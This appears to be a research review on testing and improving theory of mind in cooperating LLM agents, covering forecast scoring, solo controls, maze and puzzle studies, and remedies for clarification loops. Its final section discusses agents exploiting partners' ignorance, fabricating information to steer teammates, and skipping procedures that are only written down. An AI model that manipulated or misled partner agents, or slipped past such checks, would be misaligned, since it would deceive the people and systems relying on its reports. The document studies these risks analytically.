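A tester can check an agent's theory of mind during a task by having it forecast its partner's next move. Reid and colleagues suggest this for their invented retailer, whose inventory agent failed to foresee what the pricing agent would do. The company would run its agents through many simulated periods, with demand surges and supply delays drawn from its purchase records. Before every action, each agent would forecast what the others were about to do, and a monitor would compare the forecasts with what happened. The company would also test each agent alone. If all the agents reasoned well alone but forecast badly, the problem would probably be their assumptions about each other.

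Reid and colleagues borrow the idea of scoring forecasts from Hypothetical Minds, an agent design that tests its own guesses about other agents, but they don't specify a formula. One standard choice is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities:

B = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Here fₖ is the probability the agent gave to outcome k, and oₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the inventory agent gives an 80% chance that the pricing agent will cut prices and a 20% chance that it will raise them.

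| Forecast | What happens | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cut, 0.2 raise | Cut | (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² | 0.08 |
| 0.8 cut, 0.2 raise | Raise | (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² | 1.28 |
| 0.5 cut, 0.5 raise | Either | 0.5² + 0.5² | 0.50 |

The score penalises overconfidence. An agent that always gives 80% to its favoured outcome has to be right more than 65% of the time to beat one that always gives 50%. An agent gets its best average score by stating the probability it believes is correct.

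A predictable partner can make a poor forecaster look good. If the pricing agent raises prices 95% of the time, an agent that always forecasts a 95% chance of a rise will average 0.095 without knowing anything about the pricing agent's reasons. Evaluators should therefore compare each agent with a simple forecaster that uses only how often the partner has made each move. The most informative cases are those where the partner departs from its routine because of what it knows. For example, a testing agent may usually run the tests when new code arrives but not receive the message about the latest code. A coding agent that tracks what its partner knows will forecast that the testing agent won't run them.

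An agent may also make a good forecast and not act on it, as when Llama 2 predicted rock but failed to play paper. The monitor should therefore check whether the agent's action makes sense given its forecast. Asking for a forecast could change the agent's behaviour, because the agent then has to consider its partner before acting. To measure how agents normally behave, a tester can ask a copy of the agent instead.

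### A puzzle that any one agent can solve

The best way to tell whether an agent has trouble with its partner or with the task is to give one agent all the information and have it do the whole task alone. Hernandez and Wilson had no such control for the PARLEY puzzles, but *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) includes one in a very simple test.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to match shapes and colours to positions. Alice knows only the order of the shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each shape. Each can send messages and update its own answer. They have ten turns to solve a five-piece puzzle. In principle, they can solve a puzzle of any size in two turns by telling each other everything they know.

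Cadet and colleagues also limited the role of memory. On every turn, the software gave each agent its instructions, original clues and current answer again, along with the latest messages, so an agent's failure couldn't be due to its clues dropping out of its input.

The table gives the results for five-piece puzzles. In the last column, both agents also learned after each turn which of their two answers were correct.

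| Model | One agent with all the facts | Two agents, no feedback | Two agents, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 53% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 43% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 solved every puzzle alone but none in a pair, so the puzzle itself wasn't too hard for it. Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 83% to 37% when both agents also learned which positions were wrong in each other's answers. Alice couldn't see Bob's answer, so a list of the positions he got wrong may only have confused her.

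The messages show several wrong assumptions about partners. In one run with GPT-4o, Alice asked Bob to confirm an arrangement as though he could see her side of the puzzle. Bob replied with a new order, although he had no information about it. In another exchange, Bob listed the shapes and asked Alice to confirm their order, which was the one thing he needed. Alice mistook his question for an answer, thanked him for confirming the order, and asked for the colours, even though her half was already solved.

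Some of the trouble came from the instructions. In an early version, certain agents shared no information. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their actions, so the researchers changed the prompt to say that only messages would get through. The agents had no way to avoid any such mistake until they were told this.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 both usually solved the puzzle by sending all their information at once, so their perfect scores don't demonstrate good theory of mind. An agent that sends everything doesn't need to work out what its partner is missing. This works very well for a puzzle with five shapes, but it would use a lot of tokens if each agent held a thousand files. Juneja and colleagues limited the number of messages. A harder version could also limit their length, so that an agent would have to choose what its partner most needed to know.

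### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used a similar control with 32 models and a task that left more room for misunderstanding. They generated mazes on a six-by-six grid and made two copies of each, hiding about half the squares in each copy. Together, the copies contained the whole maze. They tested each model in three ways:

- **Alone with the complete maze**, to check that it could find a route.
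- **Alone with both incomplete copies**, to check that it could combine scattered information.
- **In a pair with a copy of itself**, where each agent had one incomplete map and up to 50 turns to talk.

The pair had to agree on every move, but Davidson and colleagues didn't tell the agents how to describe the maze. Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal. If the shortest route was eight steps, a pair that stopped two steps short would score 0.75, and one that moved away from the goal could score below zero.

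About half the models were nearly perfect when working alone with the complete maze. Roughly a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps, and almost all did worse in a pair. Some small models distilled from larger ones, including GPT-5-nano, had especially large drops.

In one failed exchange, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates to describe the maze, but one gave the row first and the other read the column first. The agents could miss this misunderstanding because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in either order. They could agree on both and still disagree about most of the other squares.

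An agent that considered how its partner might read "(1,2)" could have prevented this by stating which number was the row. Davidson and colleagues reproduce an opening message in which OpenAI's o3 did much the same, setting out a complete system for describing the maze, giving the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. Across a larger sample of conversations, pairs that did more to establish common ground scored better, even after controlling for differences such as model family and route length.

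Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the first few turns before a weaker one took over. This suggests that some weaker models can follow a shared system once it exists but are poor at setting one up.

Poor theory of mind may not explain the whole gap. A pair has to agree on one move at a time, while an agent working alone can plan the whole route and then review it. Davidson and colleagues consider it unlikely that limits on turns or context explain the drop, but the extra work of reaching agreement could still account for some of it. In a fairer solo control, the agent would also have to commit to one move at a time.

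### A test for a working pair

A team that runs its own agents could combine these methods in one test. Suppose a coder and a tester have to get a program working, and only the coder knows that the number 30 in a function means 30 seconds.

1. **Give the agents unequal information.** Each should hold facts that the other needs, and the tester agent should fail if it works without the coder. This rules out success by an agent that ignores its partner. The instructions should say what each agent knows but not what to pass on. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed a check on the quality of the private information, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because some of it now told the agents how to coordinate.
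2. **Run a solo control.** One agent receives both sets of facts, first as a single document and then as two separate ones. If it succeeds with both, lack of skill and difficulty combining information are unlikely to explain the pair's failures. It should have the same tools and total number of steps as the pair.
3. **Ask about the partner during the task.** At chosen moments, pause the run and ask several copies of the coder whether the tester knows the unit. Some questions should concern facts the tester does know, so that a coder can't score well by always assuming ignorance. Save the full prompt as well. A wrong answer can't be blamed on lost memory if the relevant message was still there, while a right answer followed by the wrong action rules out ignorance of what the partner knows.
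4. **Change the partner.** After several runs, bring in a tester that already knows the unit but has never seen the specification. A coder that keeps explaining the unit and never sends the specification has learned a routine. If it adapts, its earlier success probably didn't depend on one partner's habits. The new partner should be equally good at testing, or a fall in the score may only reflect its weaker skills.
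5. **Count repeated questions per settled point.** A point is settled when the agents' actions show that they share the same reading. Divide the number of repeated questions by the number of settled points, and report unsettled points separately. A pair that repeats four questions while settling ten points scores 0.4, and one that repeats four while settling two scores 2. This rules out treating two pairs as equally good communicators just because both finished the task. A repeat shouldn't count if the earlier answer was unclear or is no longer in the agent's input.

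Suppose the solo agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and the pair completes 55. About ten of the pair's 45 failures might have happened even with full information. Another 20 suggest a failure of literal theory of mind, because the copies wrongly say that the tester knows the unit, although the prompt contains enough to show that it doesn't. The remaining 15 suggest a failure of functional theory of mind, because the copies correctly say that the tester doesn't know the unit, but the coder never sends the information.

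The number of tasks also matters. If the coder completes 55 of 100 tasks with its first partner and 45 of 100 with a new one, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks for each partner, the same ten-percentage-point drop would be fairly strong evidence that the coder had trouble adapting.

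## What helps agents model each other and end loops?

Researchers have used written notes, prompts and training to help agents model each other, but these methods have had mixed success and do little to stop repetition. Rules about how the agents work together, such as a shared record or a limit on rounds, are better at ending loops, though some of them do so without helping the agents understand each other.

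### Keeping written beliefs

Explicit partner models are older than LLM agents. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Neubig and Bisk, 2021) studied agents that gave instructions to listeners with different language abilities. Agents that modelled their listener learned to predict its reactions, which helped them write short instructions that worked better.

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler method with GPT-4. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Each agent saw only its own room and carried wire cutters in two of the three colours, so the agents depended on each other for information and tools. In one condition, each agent kept a written summary of what it believed about the rooms and bombs. It updated the summary after every observation and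 saw it again before its next action.

After each action, Li and colleagues asked the agent whether a teammate knew the result. They also asked about second-order beliefs, such as whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to defuse every bomb | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions that the rules allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about its own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
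| Correct about a teammate's knowledge | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about second-order beliefs | 64.3% | 69.4% |

These gains are large but come from only three trials per condition. The summaries described the world, not the teammates. The agents otherwise remembered only the last two rounds, so the summaries probably helped mainly as memory. An agent that remembers what it found and what it has already reported can answer more questions about its teammates without understanding any better how they think. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' knowledge to the summary as a next step.

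The gains may not carry over to other models and tasks. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on seven collaborative tasks, using a prompting method based on Li and colleagues' work. The average score rose by 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B but fell by 2.0 for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3-8B's results also varied by task, with a gain of eight points on one and a loss of nearly nine on another.

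Written beliefs would be more useful if they included how sure the agent is. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a design called ToM-agent, which records its confidence in each belief, desire or intention it attributes to its partner, and adjusts both the attributions and its confidence in them as the conversation continues. If a coder recorded 60% confidence that the tester reads 30 as seconds, the coder would have a reason to check before relying on that belief.

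### Testing guesses about a partner

A written guess can be wrong, and an agent that keeps rereading it may only become more attached to it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that tests its guesses against what its partner does. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a record of the game so far and writes a guess about the partner's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It also sees its best earlier guesses, so it can refine them.
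2. The model predicts the partner's next move separately for each of its leading guesses, as if that guess were true.
3. The software compares the predictions with the actual move. A correct prediction earns r = 1 and a wrong one earns r = −1. The value V of the guess then changes to V + 0.3(r − V).
4. Once a guess reaches a value of 0.7, the agent plans around it until the value falls below 0.7 again. If no guess qualifies, the agent normally uses its newest one.

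A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to qualify, because its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single wrong prediction always disqualifies it. Even a guess with a value of almost 1 drops to about 0.4 and needs two more correct predictions to qualify again. Until then, one odd move may lead the agent to switch to an untested guess, which is the kind of instability that a partner model should prevent. If the step size were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same mistake would only reduce the value from 1 to 0.8. In Cross and colleagues' tests with Llama 3, smaller step sizes did better.

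The full agent, running on GPT-4, played four games with 30 scenarios. Its partners and opponents were programs whose strategies it had to work out during play. In a cooking game, where two players on opposite sides of a kitchen had to divide the work, it outperformed the other agents in every scenario. Its advantage over other LLM agents was clearest when its partner did a share of the work. When the partner did almost nothing, there was less to gain from modelling it, and the other LLM agents did fairly well.

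Hypothetical Minds also avoided a loop of alternating betrayals in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some partners played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. If both players do this, a single betrayal can lead them to keep taking turns betraying each other. Other LLM agents often fell into this cycle. Hypothetical Minds forgave some betrayals, cooperated more consistently and scored highest against these partners.

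Cross and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. GPT-4 sometimes found the right guess by reasoning alone, but scoring the guesses improved the results. This comparison used a competitive version of rock, paper, scissors, so it doesn't show which parts help agents cooperate. The researchers also ran each scenario only five times and had to write each game's rules into the prompts. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, so the method depends on a capable model.

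The partners in these games were simple programs, whereas a cooperating LLM agent may be revising its own model of its partner at the same time. The method also needs actions to test its guesses against. In the 30-second wait example, if the coder guesses that the tester has understood the unit, it can predict that the tester will set its JavaScript timer to 30,000. If the tester replies only "understood", the coder can't score that guess until the tester changes its timer.

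### Telling agents to consider each other

Developers can also instruct agents to think about their partners, which takes much less work than building a new design. The prompt that helped the PARLEY pairs included this advice, but also much else. Riedl (2025) tested such an instruction more directly in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

Ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't exchange messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 53, the sum is too low when every agent guesses 5 and too high when every agent guesses 6. Agents that all react in the same way will keep alternating between 50 and 60. To reach 53, three agents have to guess 6 while the other seven stay at 5, or the group has to find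 another uneven split.

Riedl compared three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and told the agents to think about what the others might do and how their own choices would affect the group.

To find out whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl used mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One of his measures is

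S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error says more about its next error than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

With GPT-4.1, S was above zero under all three prompts. The prompts differed more in how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. This measure was close to zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, but clearly positive when agents with personas were also told to consider each other. Under that prompt, agents also differed more consistently from one another, as if they had taken on roles.

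Yet none of the prompts significantly raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 groups, although Riedl ran 200 groups with each. He estimates that the instruction to consider others indirectly raised the rate by about three percentage points by making the agents' contributions more complementary, but the 95% interval for that effect just reaches zero.

The results for other models are no more encouraging:

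| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and instruction to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The last two columns are the fairest test of the instruction because both include personas. Success rose slightly for the larger Llama model and fell for the other three. With 100 groups for each prompt, most of these differences could be due to chance, and even Qwen3's drop from 71% to 58% is borderline. But these results show no sign that telling agents to think about each other made them much better at the game. Most groups of the smallest model never stopped alternating between guessing too high and too low.

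Riedl also found that reasoning about other agents can make a single agent's own reasoning loop. Qwen3 sometimes couldn't reconcile its search strategy with feedback that depended on nine guesses it couldn't see. It reasoned that the others might have changed their numbers, tried to work out what they had chosen, found that it couldn't, and started again. It often recognised that the group was oscillating, but this didn't help it decide.

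Riedl's remedy was to add one line to the prompt, telling an agent that had re-evaluated its guess more than once to repeat its last guess. He reports that this made the runs more reliable. The line gave the agent no information about the others, but it may have helped them as well, because they could adjust more easily to a guess that stayed the same.

### When a theory-of-mind module gets in the way

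*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) used a task where agents could talk. Three agents each supplied a small city with one resource (food, medicine or security), and a district lost health if any resource ran low. The agents took turns and posted their observations and plans in a shared memory.

Kostka and Chudziak could switch two modules on or off. One had each agent write down what it expected the others to do. The other had each agent write down its beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions. If the program found one, the agent had up to three attempts to correct itself.

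The modules' effects varied by model. GPT-4o did well in every condition, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with the expectations module alone and worse with the belief module added. Stronger models sometimes used their expectations to coordinate better, but weaker ones often mispredicted other agents' actions and then acted on those predictions.

Kostka and Chudziak also report that GPT-3.5, the weakest OpenAI model they tested, improved with both modules, and GPT-4o had little room to improve. Their results therefore don't support the simple conclusion that theory of mind helps strong models and hurts weak ones. They did no formal significance tests, and all five models are from 2024 or earlier. The agents also announced their plans in the shared memory, so they had less need to predict each other than Riedl's agents did.

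A theory-of-mind module of this kind adds its prediction to the prompt even when the prediction is inaccurate. Hypothetical Minds does check its predictions before relying on them. Developers who add such a module to a team of agents should therefore test the team with and without it, on the model they plan to use.

### Rewarding messages that inform a partner

Training could change what an agent does without adding anything to its prompt. But it is hard to decide which messages to reward, because a team's final success or failure gives little information about how much each message helped. Chen and colleagues solve this with a training game called CoSIR, in which software can calculate how much each message helps.

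In the game, a team of two to four agents has to choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table, so it has to share ratings and ask for those it lacks.

The software knows what each agent has seen and heard. It considers every complete table that fits this information and has a single best option. The probability P(y* | Kᵢ) is the share of those tables in which the truly best option, y*, comes out on top, given agent i's information Kᵢ. The team's surprisal is

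Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

added up over the agents. It falls as the agents' information points more strongly to the right answer, and a message is worth the amount by which it reduces Φ.

Suppose one agent reveals a rating, raising the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message scores 2 bits in total. It scores zero if both listeners already knew the rating. An agent can therefore score higher by telling its partners what they don't know than by repeating itself, and a small penalty for each statement makes the score for repetition slightly negative.

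An agent earns a reward for asking about a rating it lacks if a teammate has that rating. The reward depends on how much a true answer would help, and the software can score the question without waiting for a reply. Agents also earn rewards for using what they have heard, which the software checks by privately asking them for their choice and totals.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models in this game and tested them on seven other tasks, including group decisions with private facts, computations on divided data, and questions whose answers require two documents held by different agents. For comparison, they trained copies of the models in the same game but rewarded them only for the team's final result. The table shows the average score across the seven tasks.

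| Model | Before training | Rewarded for the final result | Rewarded for useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The gains of about four points are modest, and some single-task gains are very small, such as 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B on the two-document questions. But every model improved on all seven tasks, none of which involved a table of ratings. Practice in the game can't explain all of the improvement, because the models that practised for the final result gained much less.

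Chen and colleagues then used the MAST categories to look for failures in conversations from three of the tasks, pooling all three models.

| Failure | Conversations before training | Conversations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Repeating steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
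| Not recognising when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |

The agents became somewhat better at asking and listening, apparently because of the training, but they repeated themselves as much as before and were a little worse at recognising when to stop.

Withholding did not fall, even though the agents shared more. In the group-decision task, for example, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 68.5% of their private facts before training and 74.3% after. One possible explanation is that the label applies to a whole conversation, which may still count as withholding if the agents share more facts but keep back an important one. Gemma's agents disclosed only 15.3% of their private facts even after training.

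The method also needs a game in which software has a record of the right answer and of what each agent has been told. In an ordinary programming project, nobody can list every possible state of the work and count how many a message rules out. Larger models might gain less from this training if they already share most of what they know.

### Replacing conversation with a shared record

Developers can also reduce how much agents have to model each other. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five coding agents that send each other no private messages. One plans a change, and the others write the code, review it, release it for testing and reconcile the records afterwards. Each agent reads the current plan, code and test results from a shared repository, does its own part, records the result with evidence, and stops.

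Each approval applies to one exact version of the plan or code. If someone changes the code after a review, the old approval and test results no longer count. This keeps agents from acting on an outdated model of their partner.

For the 30-second wait, the coder could write "timeout: 30 seconds" in a specification that the tester reads at the start of every run. The tester wouldn't need to ask again after its harness compressed the conversation, and it would see any change the coder made. A shared record solves the problems of forgetting and outdated information, but not ambiguity. If the coder wrote "30, in the standard unit", the tester could still misread it every time.

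The evidence for this design comes from MewDesign, a company that uses it and makes an AI design product. Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from 26 pieces of work. Five proposed changes reached the stage where approval for testing was tied to an exact version. Three went on to a test release, and two stopped before the agents merged the code. In one episode, a new change cancelled an earlier approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old test results. This shows that the rules can work in practice. However, Pang and colleagues did not compare the design with agents that talk to each other, so we can't tell whether it prevents misunderstandings or saves time.

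### Deciding, limiting and stopping

Giving one agent or person the final say can end a dispute that the agents can't settle themselves. If the coder and tester keep switching units because each defers to the other, it is enough to specify in advance whose choice stands. In Pang and colleagues' system, humans have the final say on plans, test releases and anything that reaches customers.

Letting one agent decide works when the agents are choosing a convention, such as the unit for a new function, because either unit will do as long as both use it. But if the function already returns seconds and the deciding agent picks milliseconds, the agents will stop arguing without fixing the bug. Questions of fact should therefore go to whoever can check the evidence, such as the agent that can open the code.

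**A limit on rounds** always ends the conversation, but it cuts off slow pairs as well as stuck ones. Even a limit of ten rounds would cut off 14% of the very stubborn or very accommodating pairs described earlier, although all of them would eventually have matched. If the software accepts the last answer when the limit is reached, it may pass on a misunderstanding. It would be safer to send both agents' readings to someone who can decide between them.

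**Stopping when a turn adds nothing new** is more selective but harder to program. The software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also has to look further back than the previous turn, because two agents that swap units every round change something each time but keep returning to where they started. Comparing what the agents do, such as how the tester sets its timer, would be more reliable than comparing what they write.

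Asking again is sometimes sensible, so the rule shouldn't end the conversation at the first repeat. It could require a different kind of message, such as the tester's own interpretation, which a third party such as AgentAsk could request. The software would then need to stop the agents only if this attempt at repair also failed.

| Remedy | Does it repair understanding? | Does it end a loop? |
|---|---|---|
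| Written beliefs | Yes, if the agent had forgotten something | Only if forgetting caused the loop |
| Tested guesses about a partner | Yes, if the partner's actions are informative | Sometimes, as with tit-for-tat |
| Prompt to consider others | Sometimes | Unreliably, and it can start one |
| Rewards for useful information | Partly | Not on the evidence so far |
| Shared record | Yes for lost or outdated facts, no for ambiguous ones | Often, by making the question unnecessary |
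| Named decider | Only if the decider explains or checks the facts | Yes |
| Limit on rounds | No | Yes |
| Stopping when nothing is new | Only if it prompts a different message | Yes, if the software recognises the repetition |

None of the studies here measured how well the last three remedies end clarification loops, so the entries for those remedies are based on reasoning about how they work.

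### Could better partner models make agents manipulative?

An agent that knows what its partner doesn't know can fill the gap or take advantage of it. Hypothetical Minds used its model of the other player both to share the work in the cooking game and to beat opponents whose habits it had worked out in rock, paper, scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it betrayed certain partners that had started by betraying it, which got them to switch to cooperating. Both sides gained, but an agent with other aims could use the same skill to steer a partner against the partner's own interests.

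These games are weak evidence of a danger between cooperating agents. The rules rewarded winning, and the opponents were programs that exchanged no messages, so the agent had no chance to lie to them. The games do show that a method for modelling others can serve either purpose.

Chen and colleagues had to guard against a related problem in their training game. An agent rewarded simply for moving its teammates towards the right option could invent a rating that favoured that option. So the researchers reward a statement only if it is true and the agent has evidence for it, and they penalise fabrication. This partly answers the worry by showing that developers can reward an agent for informing its partner without rewarding every successful attempt to influence it. But the agents all had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay honest if they could gain by misleading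 each other.

Another reply is that poor understanding currently does more harm than skilful manipulation. Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that most risks to organisations came from agents with too little ability. They were considering agents controlled by one organisation, and they advised readers to follow research on strategic deception as models improved. Their judgement is more than a year old, and it gives a reason to fix misunderstandings but isn't evidence that stronger theory of mind is safe.

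Developers can also limit the effect of misleading messages. In Pang and colleagues' system, the agent that releases code for testing has to check that the right version is running and healthy, rather than rely on a report that the release succeeded. Even an agent that understood its partners very well would have trouble persuading them to skip that check. But the protection is incomplete, because some of the system's prohibitions are only written procedures that an agent can choose not to follow.
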